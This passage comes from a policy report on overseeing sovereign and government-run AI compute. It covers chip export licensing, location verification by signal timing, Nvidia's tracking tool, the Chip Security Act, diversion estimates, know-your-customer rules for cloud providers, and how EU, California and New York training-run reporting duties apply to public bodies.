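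BIS has been more open about its terms for China. In January 2026, it published a rule in the Federal Register setting conditions for licensing certain chips to Chinese customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the United States. The recipient must also check its own customers rigorously, to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Both conditions concern who gets the computing power and don't cover what models the recipient trains.

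A license can therefore set conditions on the operator and customers as well as the location. If a foreign government breaks the conditions, BIS's main threat is to withhold the next delivery. The November rule relies on the same threat. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

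This threat is serious for a government that wants to stay near the frontier, because that government needs many more chips every year. The threat matters less to a government that already has several thousand chips and only wants to train a model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Delivery and installation

US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they thought likely to end up in China, according to a news report republished in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Two people with direct knowledge said that the devices were put only in selected shipments under investigation. The trackers can help build a criminal case, but they don't provide a general record of whether chips arrive.

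Chipmakers such as Nvidia also inspect some customers' sites after shipment to confirm that their products are where the rules permit. An inspection can reveal a shortfall if the inspector knows how many chips the customer bought. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a possible case involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has established what happened to the other 50,000, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

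A shortfall of that size would be hard to hide at a public supercomputer. JUPITER stands in a known building, its operators publish its measured speed, and outside scientists run their programs on it. If a third of its chips were missing, it would run noticeably slower than specified.

A closed military site has no outside users, and Nvidia's staff can enter only if the host government agrees. International inspectors would also need the government's consent, normally through a treaty. A supplier can make access a condition of sale, but the buyer could still refuse entry once it has the chips.

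### Measuring location by signal delay

Inspectors cannot visit every data center often, so most proposals for later checks rely on signals. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip sends back proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data center walls.

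Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second. The time covers both directions, so the chip can be no farther away than:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip should be somewhere in Malaysia. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km away. A signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back through fiber, so an answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen.

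The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment and the chip take time to respond, so the chip looks farther away than it is. An operator can delay the answer further but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in ordinary fiber, so a cautious authority would use 300,000 km per second and conclude that the chip is within 1,500 km. With several servers in different places, the authority can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

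The timing is useful only if the answer comes from the right chip, so each chip needs a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot copy to another machine. Otherwise, a different computer at the approved site could answer instead.

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rated signal timing, which it calls ping-based location verification, above other ways to locate a chip remotely, and above inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips. It considered only physical inspection similarly feasible. Signal timing costs less than inspection and copes better with a growing number of chips.

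The paper proposes using signals to produce leads and inspectors to follow them up. It recommends that BIS first let companies choose their own methods and require particular ones only after a trial period. In its preferred design, a single body would know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. An independent organization certified by BIS would run the servers, so that no company would be checking its own sales.

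CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the system to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received too little attention. The best possible accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of signals in fiber, 32 km adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so small unexplained delays affect the location estimate. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

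An error of 20 miles (about 32 km) matters little for detecting whether a chip has gone from Malaysia to China, but it matters more when the owner is a state. A government could move chips from a university to a military laboratory across the same city, and the measured location might not change. The error could also hide some moves across national borders. The centers of Singapore and Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, for example, are only about 25 km apart.

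A state may also object to an American-certified body regularly contacting its computers. A government that needs the chips may accept the checks anyway. Even then, signal timing cannot work on many of the most sensitive computers, because they have no outside network connection.

### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Nvidia already has a system of this general kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS can use the records in audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for non-U.S. "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

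The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would equal about 250,000 H100s in computing power, less than 2% of the world's Nvidia total at the end of 2025. The tool also relies on signed reports that the chips produce about themselves. According to Voltgrid News, only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support these reports. JUPITER's chips and the H100s at Jean Zay are from older generations.

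The requirement probably won't cover many state-run machines, old or new. A research center that gives scientists free access to a supercomputer is not a neocloud. A domestically run machine is more likely to be covered if its operator sells computing power, as HUMAIN does. Like much of compute oversight, the requirement applies to companies that have customers, but not to a government that uses its own chips.

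### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for exported advanced AI chips. The bill does not name particular countries or types of customer, so it would cover chips for JUPITER as well as chips for a Malaysian cloud company.

By December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defense authorization act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had given it the day before. The final text of the defense act had not yet been released, so the bill's inclusion was not complete. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century.

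The most detailed public version is the one the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the approved site, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them.

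The audits are the most relevant option for sensitive government machines. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents them as a way to cover data centers that have no network connection. This would solve the technical problem, but the host government would still have to agree to let the auditors in.

The bill would not give BIS a way to switch chips off. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text cannot be read to require a "kill switch" or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a set area. An earlier policy institute paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, had suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. The bill's limit makes tracking easier to accept for a government that fears dependence on foreign technology, but it also means that BIS could discover a breach at a state-run site and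 have no direct way to stop it.

The chip industry's public doubts about tracking differ from what Nvidia reportedly told a lawmaker in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some customers, which supports Foster's account.

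Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that location tracking is too simple for the complex ways companies build, deploy and move chips. This is a fair criticism of any scheme that relies on signals alone, though CSET researchers accept much of it and still see value in the leads that tracking produces.

### Resale and missing chips

AI chips fall behind the frontier within a few years, and their owners may then sell them. Under the November rule, a later transfer within a country or to another one can need a license, as the first export did, but BIS can enforce this only if it learns of the transfer. The single record of intended locations in CSET's design would make transfers easier to detect, because responsibility for tracking the chips would not pass from one owner to the next.

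A government may transfer chips without selling them. One ministry can give a cluster to another, or a state can lend one to an ally. These transfers may leave no invoice or customs declaration for BIS to find, and if the chips move less than 20 miles, signal timing may not reveal the move either.

The number of chips diverted despite the present system is the best measure of how well it works. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI compute, about a third of China's, and more than 27 times JUPITER's capacity.

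Publicly alleged cases of diversion add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of diversion becomes public. It considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000. A second estimate, based on reports about sellers inside China, had a median of about 700,000. It is encouraging that the two roughly agree, but both rely on investigative reporting and may share some errors.

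On the evidence so far, sovereign programs have not been the main source of missing chips. The suspected diverters in Epoch AI's list of cases are all companies, brokers or private individuals, and none is a national computing program. This may be because governments usually want to keep the chips they have paid for, but investigators might also be slower to uncover or publicize a case involving a friendly state.

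### What a known location reveals

Most chip tracking is designed to detect chips that are in the wrong place. A national cluster will usually pass this test because its chips are where the government said they would be. Tracking works well for such a cluster, but it confirms a location that few people doubted, since the government has spent heavily on the building and its power supply and often wants the public to know about it.

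Tracking does give the authority an upper limit on how much computation a machine can do in a given time. Poland's Helios would need about 20 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An authority that knows the number of chips can conclude, without asking Poland anything, that Helios alone will not produce a model above that threshold within a year. The same conclusion would hold for most of the smaller clusters in the CNAS index.

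For a large machine, the upper limit on computation reveals much less about how the machine is used. In a year, JUPITER could complete about 30 training runs at the EU's threshold or three at 10^26 FLOP. Its operators could instead spend the whole year on climate models and physics without training any large AI models. Location tracking could not distinguish these uses, because the chips would stay in the same building in Jülich and a landmark server would measure the same delay.

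Transformer notes that signal timing does not expose the data that chips process. Supporters consider this a strength because it should make the method more acceptable to a government with military or medical secrets. It also prevents an authority from using the method to distinguish a frontier training run from a weather forecast.

The upper limit also depends on counting all the chips a government can use, so it fails if the government has a second cluster the authority doesn't know about, links several sites for one training run, or rents more capacity abroad. US export records may also miss chips from suppliers outside American control, such as Huawei. Tracking can narrow a list of nearly two hundred national projects to the few large enough to matter, but the authority would need information from the operators to know what those machines are computing.

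## Customer checks when the state runs the computers

Chip tracking can confirm that a cluster is where it should be, but not who is using it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to get that information from the companies that rent out computing power, which already know a good deal about their customers from billing them. In a sovereign program, the customer may be a ministry, and the provider may belong to the same government as the authority.

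### Identify, trace, watch, report

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes customer checks modeled on the rules for banks. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the level of GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have qualified at the time.

The provider would first identify the customer by collecting the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, list of directors and tax number, and checking them against government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power was for.

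Next, it would look for the real owner, since a buyer can hide behind a shell company. Under the US reporting rule that Egan and Heim adopt, a "beneficial owner" is an individual who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it.

Once the customer starts work, the provider would watch how much computing power it uses. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can do this without looking at the customer's data or code. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 performs about 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, which gives the number of chip-hours needed to reach the EU's threshold:

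10^25 ÷ (1.44×10^18) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about 3.5 million and 5.6 million chip-hours in this example. A cluster the size of JUPITER would use 6.9 million chip-hours in 12 days, so the 80% warning would leave the provider less than two and a half days to act. Egan and Heim think providers would rarely be caught off guard, because a customer who wants thousands of chips normally has to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team.

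Chip-hours are an imprecise measure of training compute because the provider doesn't see how efficiently the chips are working. If it cautiously assumed that they always ran at full speed, it would have to act once a customer reached 2.8 million chip-hours. The hours also include failed experiments and test runs. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use may be two to four times the compute of the final training run.

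Finally, the provider would report some customers to the government and refuse others. Reasons to report a customer would include being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need. If a customer reached the threshold before the provider finished its checks, the provider would cut off access.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several accounts or providers. Banks call this "structuring", and it became common after US law required them to report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to compare records to catch it, which may require an antitrust exemption. But a government could split its work between a rented cloud and its own machine, and the cloud company would see only the rented part.

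### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a follow-up paper by Heim, Fist and colleagues, sets out four roles for companies that provide compute. As *securers*, they protect models and hardware from theft and attack. As *record keepers*, they collect information about customers that a regulator can use. As *verifiers*, they check whether customers' claims about their activities are true. As *enforcers*, they limit or end service to customers that break the rules.

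A government data center can do well at security and record-keeping. It may be better protected against spies than a commercial one, and its operators need usage records to run the machine. Verification and enforcement are harder because the provider must be able to question its customer and act against it, and an employee of a research ministry is in a weak position to do either when the customer is the minister.

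Enforcement also depends on customers renting their compute. Egan and Heim prefer restricting cloud access over restricting chip sales, partly because a provider can end access at any time, while a seller cannot take back an exported chip. A government that buys its own chips cannot be cut off this way, and some governments buy them mainly for that reason.

### What US law requires

The United States has no general duty of this kind in force for cloud companies. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. According to the National Law Review, it would have required American cloud infrastructure providers to keep a written customer identification program similar to a bank's. The proposal was based on President Trump's January 2021 order against malicious cyber activity, which Egan and Heim had suggested building on.

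The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, listed it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A later bill also suggests the rule is unfinished. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Congress would have less need for a voluntary scheme if providers already had to know and report their customers.

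The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to American-controlled technology in the same way as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, where the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would not have to use this power, and cloud companies would have no new obligations until it wrote regulations.

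That definition fits a cloud customer better than a state that uses its own machine. A scientist in Berlin who logs in to JUPITER, in Jülich, is a remote user, but a government employee who works in the same building as a cluster is not.

The Senate must pass the bill before it can become law, and the department's actions since then suggest that it has not. When BIS addressed remote access in November 2026, it relied on its existing power over exports. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position. Its license requirement applies mainly to chips bound for data centers that serve companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. However, data centers that were already providing significant compute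 to such companies must get a license to continue, according to Morrison Foerster.

In practice, this makes customer checks necessary abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Morrison Foerster says the limit of about 760 H100s applies to the combined total across linked data centers. A national program could not avoid the limit by serving a Chinese company from several smaller networked sites.

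These checks mainly establish whether the customer is from China or another listed country. They reveal something about the customer's work only when a data center relies on the license exemption for commercial recommender systems, because it must then know that the customer is running one. A European ministry training a model far above 10^26 FLOP on its own cluster would raise no concern under this rule.

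BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export control system. It may also temporarily ban exports to the foreign companies and individuals involved, or put them on its Entity List of restricted parties. These threats could work against a state that runs its own machine and needs more chips, but they concern access by the listed countries, not the state's own use.

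### The same checks in three types of program

Customer checks are easiest when a foreign company runs the sovereign cloud. Oracle operates the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, so a company outside the emirate's government knows how many chips are in use and for how long. The customer is obviously the government, but if it shares the capacity among its agencies, Oracle's contract may not show which agency is the actual user. Egan and Heim propose that providers look into anyone to whom a customer sublets capacity, and providers could check agencies in the same way.

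Tracing ownership helps little with state customers. The 25% test is meant to identify individual owners, and no individual owns a quarter of a ministry or of a state-owned company such as HUMAIN. A provider could name the officials who control such a customer, but it would learn little beyond what it already knew when it signed the contract.

An American authority might not be able to get Oracle's records, because the United States can demand them but the Emirates can forbid the company to hand them over. Amazon designed its European Sovereign Cloud with this type of conflict in mind, and says the cloud has separate billing and usage metering systems inside the EU. Those systems produce the figures a KYC check needs. US courts still have power over the American parent company, but it may have to overcome legal and technical barriers it created itself to provide those figures.

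When a domestic company runs the computers, it holds the customer records and answers first to its own government. If the company is private and serves many customers, that government can apply KYC rules much as it would to any cloud company. Foreign authorities have to rely on conditions attached to the chips, like those in the Federal Register rule on exports to China. In a case like HUMAIN's, the state also owns the provider, so the company would be checking customers on behalf of an owner that might also be a customer.

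SK Telecom bought the chips for South Korea's A.X K1 and trained the model itself, so there was no separate provider to check the developer. Egan and Heim suggest extending the scheme to companies that own enough computing power to exceed the threshold, which would have to monitor themselves and keep records. They expect this extension to require new legal authority in the United States.

On a state-run machine, the provider, customer and regulator may all be parts of one government. If a defense ministry trains a model on its own cluster, it can identify itself as the customer, count its own chip-hours and decide whether to report the result to another ministry, but none of these steps gives an outsider any assurance. The procedure works better when the parts of government are separate, for example when a research center runs the machine and an independent regulator has a legal right to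 see its records.

Banking offers a partial model for checks between countries. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards for how its members supervise banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for compute. That body could assess whether a country requires its cloud companies to check their customers. Extending its reviews to the government's own computers would be a much larger step, because it would then be assessing what the state does with them as well as how it regulates companies.

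### How public supercomputers admit users

Most public supercomputers serve scientists rather than a single ministry. The scientists have to apply for time, and their applications create records similar to a KYC file.

EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, co-owns machines such as JUPITER. Applicants name a lead researcher and an institution, describe the project and request a number of hours on a particular machine. Outside experts review large requests for scientific merit, and technical staff check that the software can use the machine. EuroHPC intends its computing time for civilian work. It publishes a list of approved projects with titles, lead researchers and institutions, and asks each project for a report at the end.

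Awards of computing time are capped, and most are small by the standards of frontier AI. Companies that want to develop AI on EuroHPC's machines can apply through a "Fast Lane" for up to 50,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of the 6.9 million needed for 10^25 FLOP. A company that wants more must justify its request more fully.

France has a similar national procedure for Jean Zay. Researchers apply through GENCI, the agency that funds the country's public supercomputers. GENCI handles small requests throughout the year and sends larger ones to committees of scientists. Access is free for open research if the researchers publish their results. The computing center also accepts connections only from registered network addresses, so its staff can tell which institution a user is connecting from.

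Bloom, the multilingual model that Hugging Face and its partners trained on Jean Zay, shows how much outsiders can learn through these procedures. The developers published the model, its training data sources and details of the run. Bloom is the largest well-known language model from Jean Zay, with 176 billion parameters, and was trained on 366 billion tokens. Anyone can therefore use the rule applied to A.X K1 to calculate that its training took about 3.9×10^23 FLOP, or about one twenty-sixth of the EU's threshold.

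An overseer can learn more from these records, in several ways, than from a commercial cloud's. A cloud company knows who pays and how many chip-hours they use, but it may have only a sentence about the purpose, which Egan and Heim acknowledge it can rarely verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. A EuroHPC applicant has to explain the method well enough to convince other scientists before the work begins. The basic facts are then public, whereas an authority needs a legal power to see a cloud company's customer list.

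Public awards also allow a simple accounting check. JUPITER's 24,000 chips provide about 210 million chip-hours a year if they run without interruption. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3% of that, and one of 10^26 FLOP about a third. If published awards accounted for 90% of the machine's time, the remaining 10% would be too little for a run of 10^26 FLOP but enough for three of 10^25 FLOP.

An overseer would need the complete accounts to do this. EuroHPC allocates only the EU's half of JUPITER, and German institutions allocate the rest. Half of the machine's yearly hours would be enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP, so an overseer could not rule out such a run from the European list alone. Awards also show only planned use, so the overseer would have to see the operator's logs to find out how many hours a project used.

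These records cover only the users who apply, which is their greatest weakness. A government that wanted to train a model in secret would reserve part of the machine by order, or use a closed cluster with no application process, rather than submit a proposal for peer review. Public allocation records are therefore good evidence of how scientists and companies use state-run machines, but weak evidence of the state's own use.

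### Legal reach by location and by operator

An authority that wants a provider's records needs a legal claim to them, based on the data center's location or the operator's nationality. A government can send officials to a data center on its own territory and, if necessary, have the power cut off.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) examines which governments have this kind of reach over AI. It surveys where the largest cloud companies offer AI chips to the public and sorts countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suitable for developing advanced models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public cloud chips for AI. By this measure, most governments have no large training cluster on their territory to regulate.

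Sovereign programs could change that, because a country in either of the other two groups gains territorial control over training hardware when it builds its own cluster. The survey counts only public cloud services, so it would not record the change if the state owned the cluster. JUPITER and Jean Zay are both outside its scope.

Richardson and colleagues object that earlier maps of AI infrastructure, including *Compute North vs. Compute South*, assume that a data center's location determines who controls it. They collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States to estimate how much of this infrastructure a foreign government could reach through its own companies.

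The researchers searched for sovereign compute projects in 193 countries and found some in 123. For each country, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about such projects, then reviewed the news articles, government announcements and industry reports it found and checked every entry by hand. The projects, some of them only planned, represent about $360 billion of investment. The researchers counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or sold cloud services from it. Because chip counts were public for few projects, they used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

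| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic operator | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of the capacity, as measured by investment. If they also ran all the projects with no identified operator, their share of capacity would be 84%. If domestic operators ran all of those projects instead, the domestic share would rise from 11% to 47%. The data are compatible with both extremes, so they cannot show how much of the world's new computing capacity domestic operators run.

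The missing operators matter especially for sovereign programs. Some of the projects were still being planned and may not have chosen an operator. Others may be state-run machines. The researchers defined an operator as a company, which may have excluded universities and ministries that run their own computers. Nearly all the projects described as supercomputers were public or public-private.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They start from another firm's estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil, and add the American operators' share of the remaining 46%:

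0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The 76% figure is probably too high for government machines. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, which leaves out most public supercomputers. Data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the growth in sovereign infrastructure that CNAS recorded. But hyperscalers have since increased their share of AI chips, which would tend to raise the American total.

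A legal claim also doesn't guarantee useful records. The list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space, power and network connections for its customers' servers. Such a company knows who its tenants are but may know little about their chips. Even where the operator has good records, Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate with the host country to get them, as it has over data covered by the CLOUD Act.

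The paper finds few alternatives to export controls for the 52% of investment without a known American operator. It identifies more than $10 billion of projects, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, that have no known American or Chinese operator. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs, so the United States had influence over these programs when they bought their hardware. But there may be no American company inside the data center that it can ask about the users.

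### When the state cannot check its provider

By contrast, governments that rely on private providers may have a clear legal right to the records but no good way to tell whether they are true. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would notice that a provider had failed to apply the rules or deliberately ignored them. The provider understands its systems much better than the regulator does, and it produces the logs that the regulator would use to check its compliance.

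Bank regulation suggests that this risk is real. The United States began requiring banks to report large transactions in the early 1970s, but for more than a decade regulators did little to enforce the rule and most banks did not comply. Reporting rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Enforcement now takes considerable resources. The 2024 federal budget gave the US Treasury's financial crimes unit $229 million and funding for 350 staff.

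Few countries could assemble a comparable team for AI. A small state that hires a hyperscaler to run its sovereign cloud may have a handful of officials who can interpret the logs, and the hyperscaler they are meant to check may be the only company able to explain the logs to them. Egan and Heim recommend spot checks, outside experts and rewards for employees who report violations. These would help, but a small state would struggle to impose a serious penalty on a company whose services its ministries use every day.

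A state-run machine largely avoids this problem because the government's own staff run the software that assigns chips to users. They can see who used how many chips, and for how long, without relying on a company's word. A government that moves its work from a foreign company's cloud to its own cluster may therefore know more about how its country uses AI chips, while every other government knows less.

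## Reporting training runs carried out by governments

The duty to report a training run falls on the developer, so it can apply to an organization that owns its chips and has no outside compute provider. Training-run reporting therefore seems to be the best of the three instruments for overseeing a government that trains its own model. Whether it applies to a government depends mostly on how each law defines "provider", "person" or "entity".

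### How a reporting duty works

The developer counts the operations itself and has to know which work to include. California and New York count the original training run and any later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer can therefore cross a threshold months after the main run by continuing to modify the model.

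The laws differ in when the duty to report starts. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so the notice should usually arrive before training ends.

California's SB 53, by contrast, uses training compute to decide who is covered but doesn't require a report on the training run itself. An organization becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a run above 10^26 FLOP, but its main report is due only when it releases the model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the report's contents, which include the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Larger developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. A government that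 trains a model for its own use might never release it, so a similar rule might never require this report.

Developers must also report safety incidents. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone could soon die, and New York allows 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public research center with little turnover would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which is small compared with the cost of the hardware. A run of 5×10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 16,000 H100s, which cost more than $500 million at their launch price. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.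 New York has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

### Public bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that names governments as possible developers. *Article 3* defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model and places it on the market, so a ministry or a national laboratory can be a provider. Under *Recital 23*, the Act also applies to the EU's own institutions when they provide AI systems.

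Foreign states can be providers too, because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN offered a large model in the EU, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. The Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a foreign ministry, but it could keep the ministry's model off the EU market.

The duty falls on the developer, not the hardware's owner, so JUPITER's operators do not become providers when someone else trains a model on their machine.

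The Act's references to the market limit all this considerably. The European Commission's *Article 3* page confirms that a free model can be on the market, but a model that never leaves a ministry normally isn't. The Act also defines supply to the market as occurring "in the course of a commercial activity". A public laboratory that gives its model away could argue that it is not engaged in commerce, though the words "free of charge" suggest that the lack of payment would not settle the matter.

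Some government use still counts as placing a model on the market. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can do this by building the model into its own AI system and putting that system into service. A tax authority that trained a model and used it to answer taxpayers' questions could therefore be covered.

The Act also exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the amended chapter, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, still lists research exemptions. These exemptions could cover a model that scientists build to study language models and never offer to anyone else.

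The military exclusion matters most for sovereign programs. The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organization is involved, so a private contractor working for a defense ministry gets the same exclusion as the ministry. The Commission could not easily close this gap with an amendment, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

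### "Person" in California and New York

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that New York defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained" a frontier model. SB 53 also uses "person". Neither law lists public authorities the way the AI Act does.

American courts often interpret "person" to exclude the government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on a long-standing presumption to this effect when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to use a procedure for challenging patents. State courts have their own rules and make exceptions, so it is uncertain whether a state university or a foreign ministry would have to comply with SB 53. Federal laboratories, such as the one in Livermore, California, that houses the supercomputer El Capitan, are a clearer case,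 because a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without the consent of Congress.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful federal government activity", as Goodwin notes, so even a private developer's duties don't cover what the federal government lawfully does with the developer's model.

Public developers would also avoid the heavier duties because they have too little revenue. Both states impose these duties only on "large" frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A national laboratory could spend billions on training and have almost no revenue. California's fines also apply only to large developers.

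California and New York treat their own public computers differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53's provision for CalCompute, a public cluster at the University of California for startups and researchers. SB 53 has no explicit exemption for universities. New York supports a university computing consortium called Empire AI, and its law exempts both the consortium and accredited universities engaged in academic research. An accredited university that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP for academic research would therefore be exempt in New York but possibly covered in California.

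SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The federal duty that ended in 2025

For a short time, the US government required companies to report directly on training and hardware. President Biden imposed these requirements in Executive Order 14110 under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to report planned and ongoing training above 10^26 FLOP. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the order had two complementary definitions of the models it covered, one based on what a model could do and the other on a number that the Commerce Department could update.

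A second duty, worded more broadly, required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" with a very large cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. If JUPITER had been in the United States, it would have fallen below this threshold even by its highest rating.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make both reporting duties quarterly. It would have applied to "U.S. persons", so a foreign government would not have had to report a cluster in its own country. Biden handled American military and intelligence uses of AI in a separate national security memorandum.

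President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never finished the rule. The federal government did not replace the duty, and states began to pass their own laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that suggested several ways to challenge such laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

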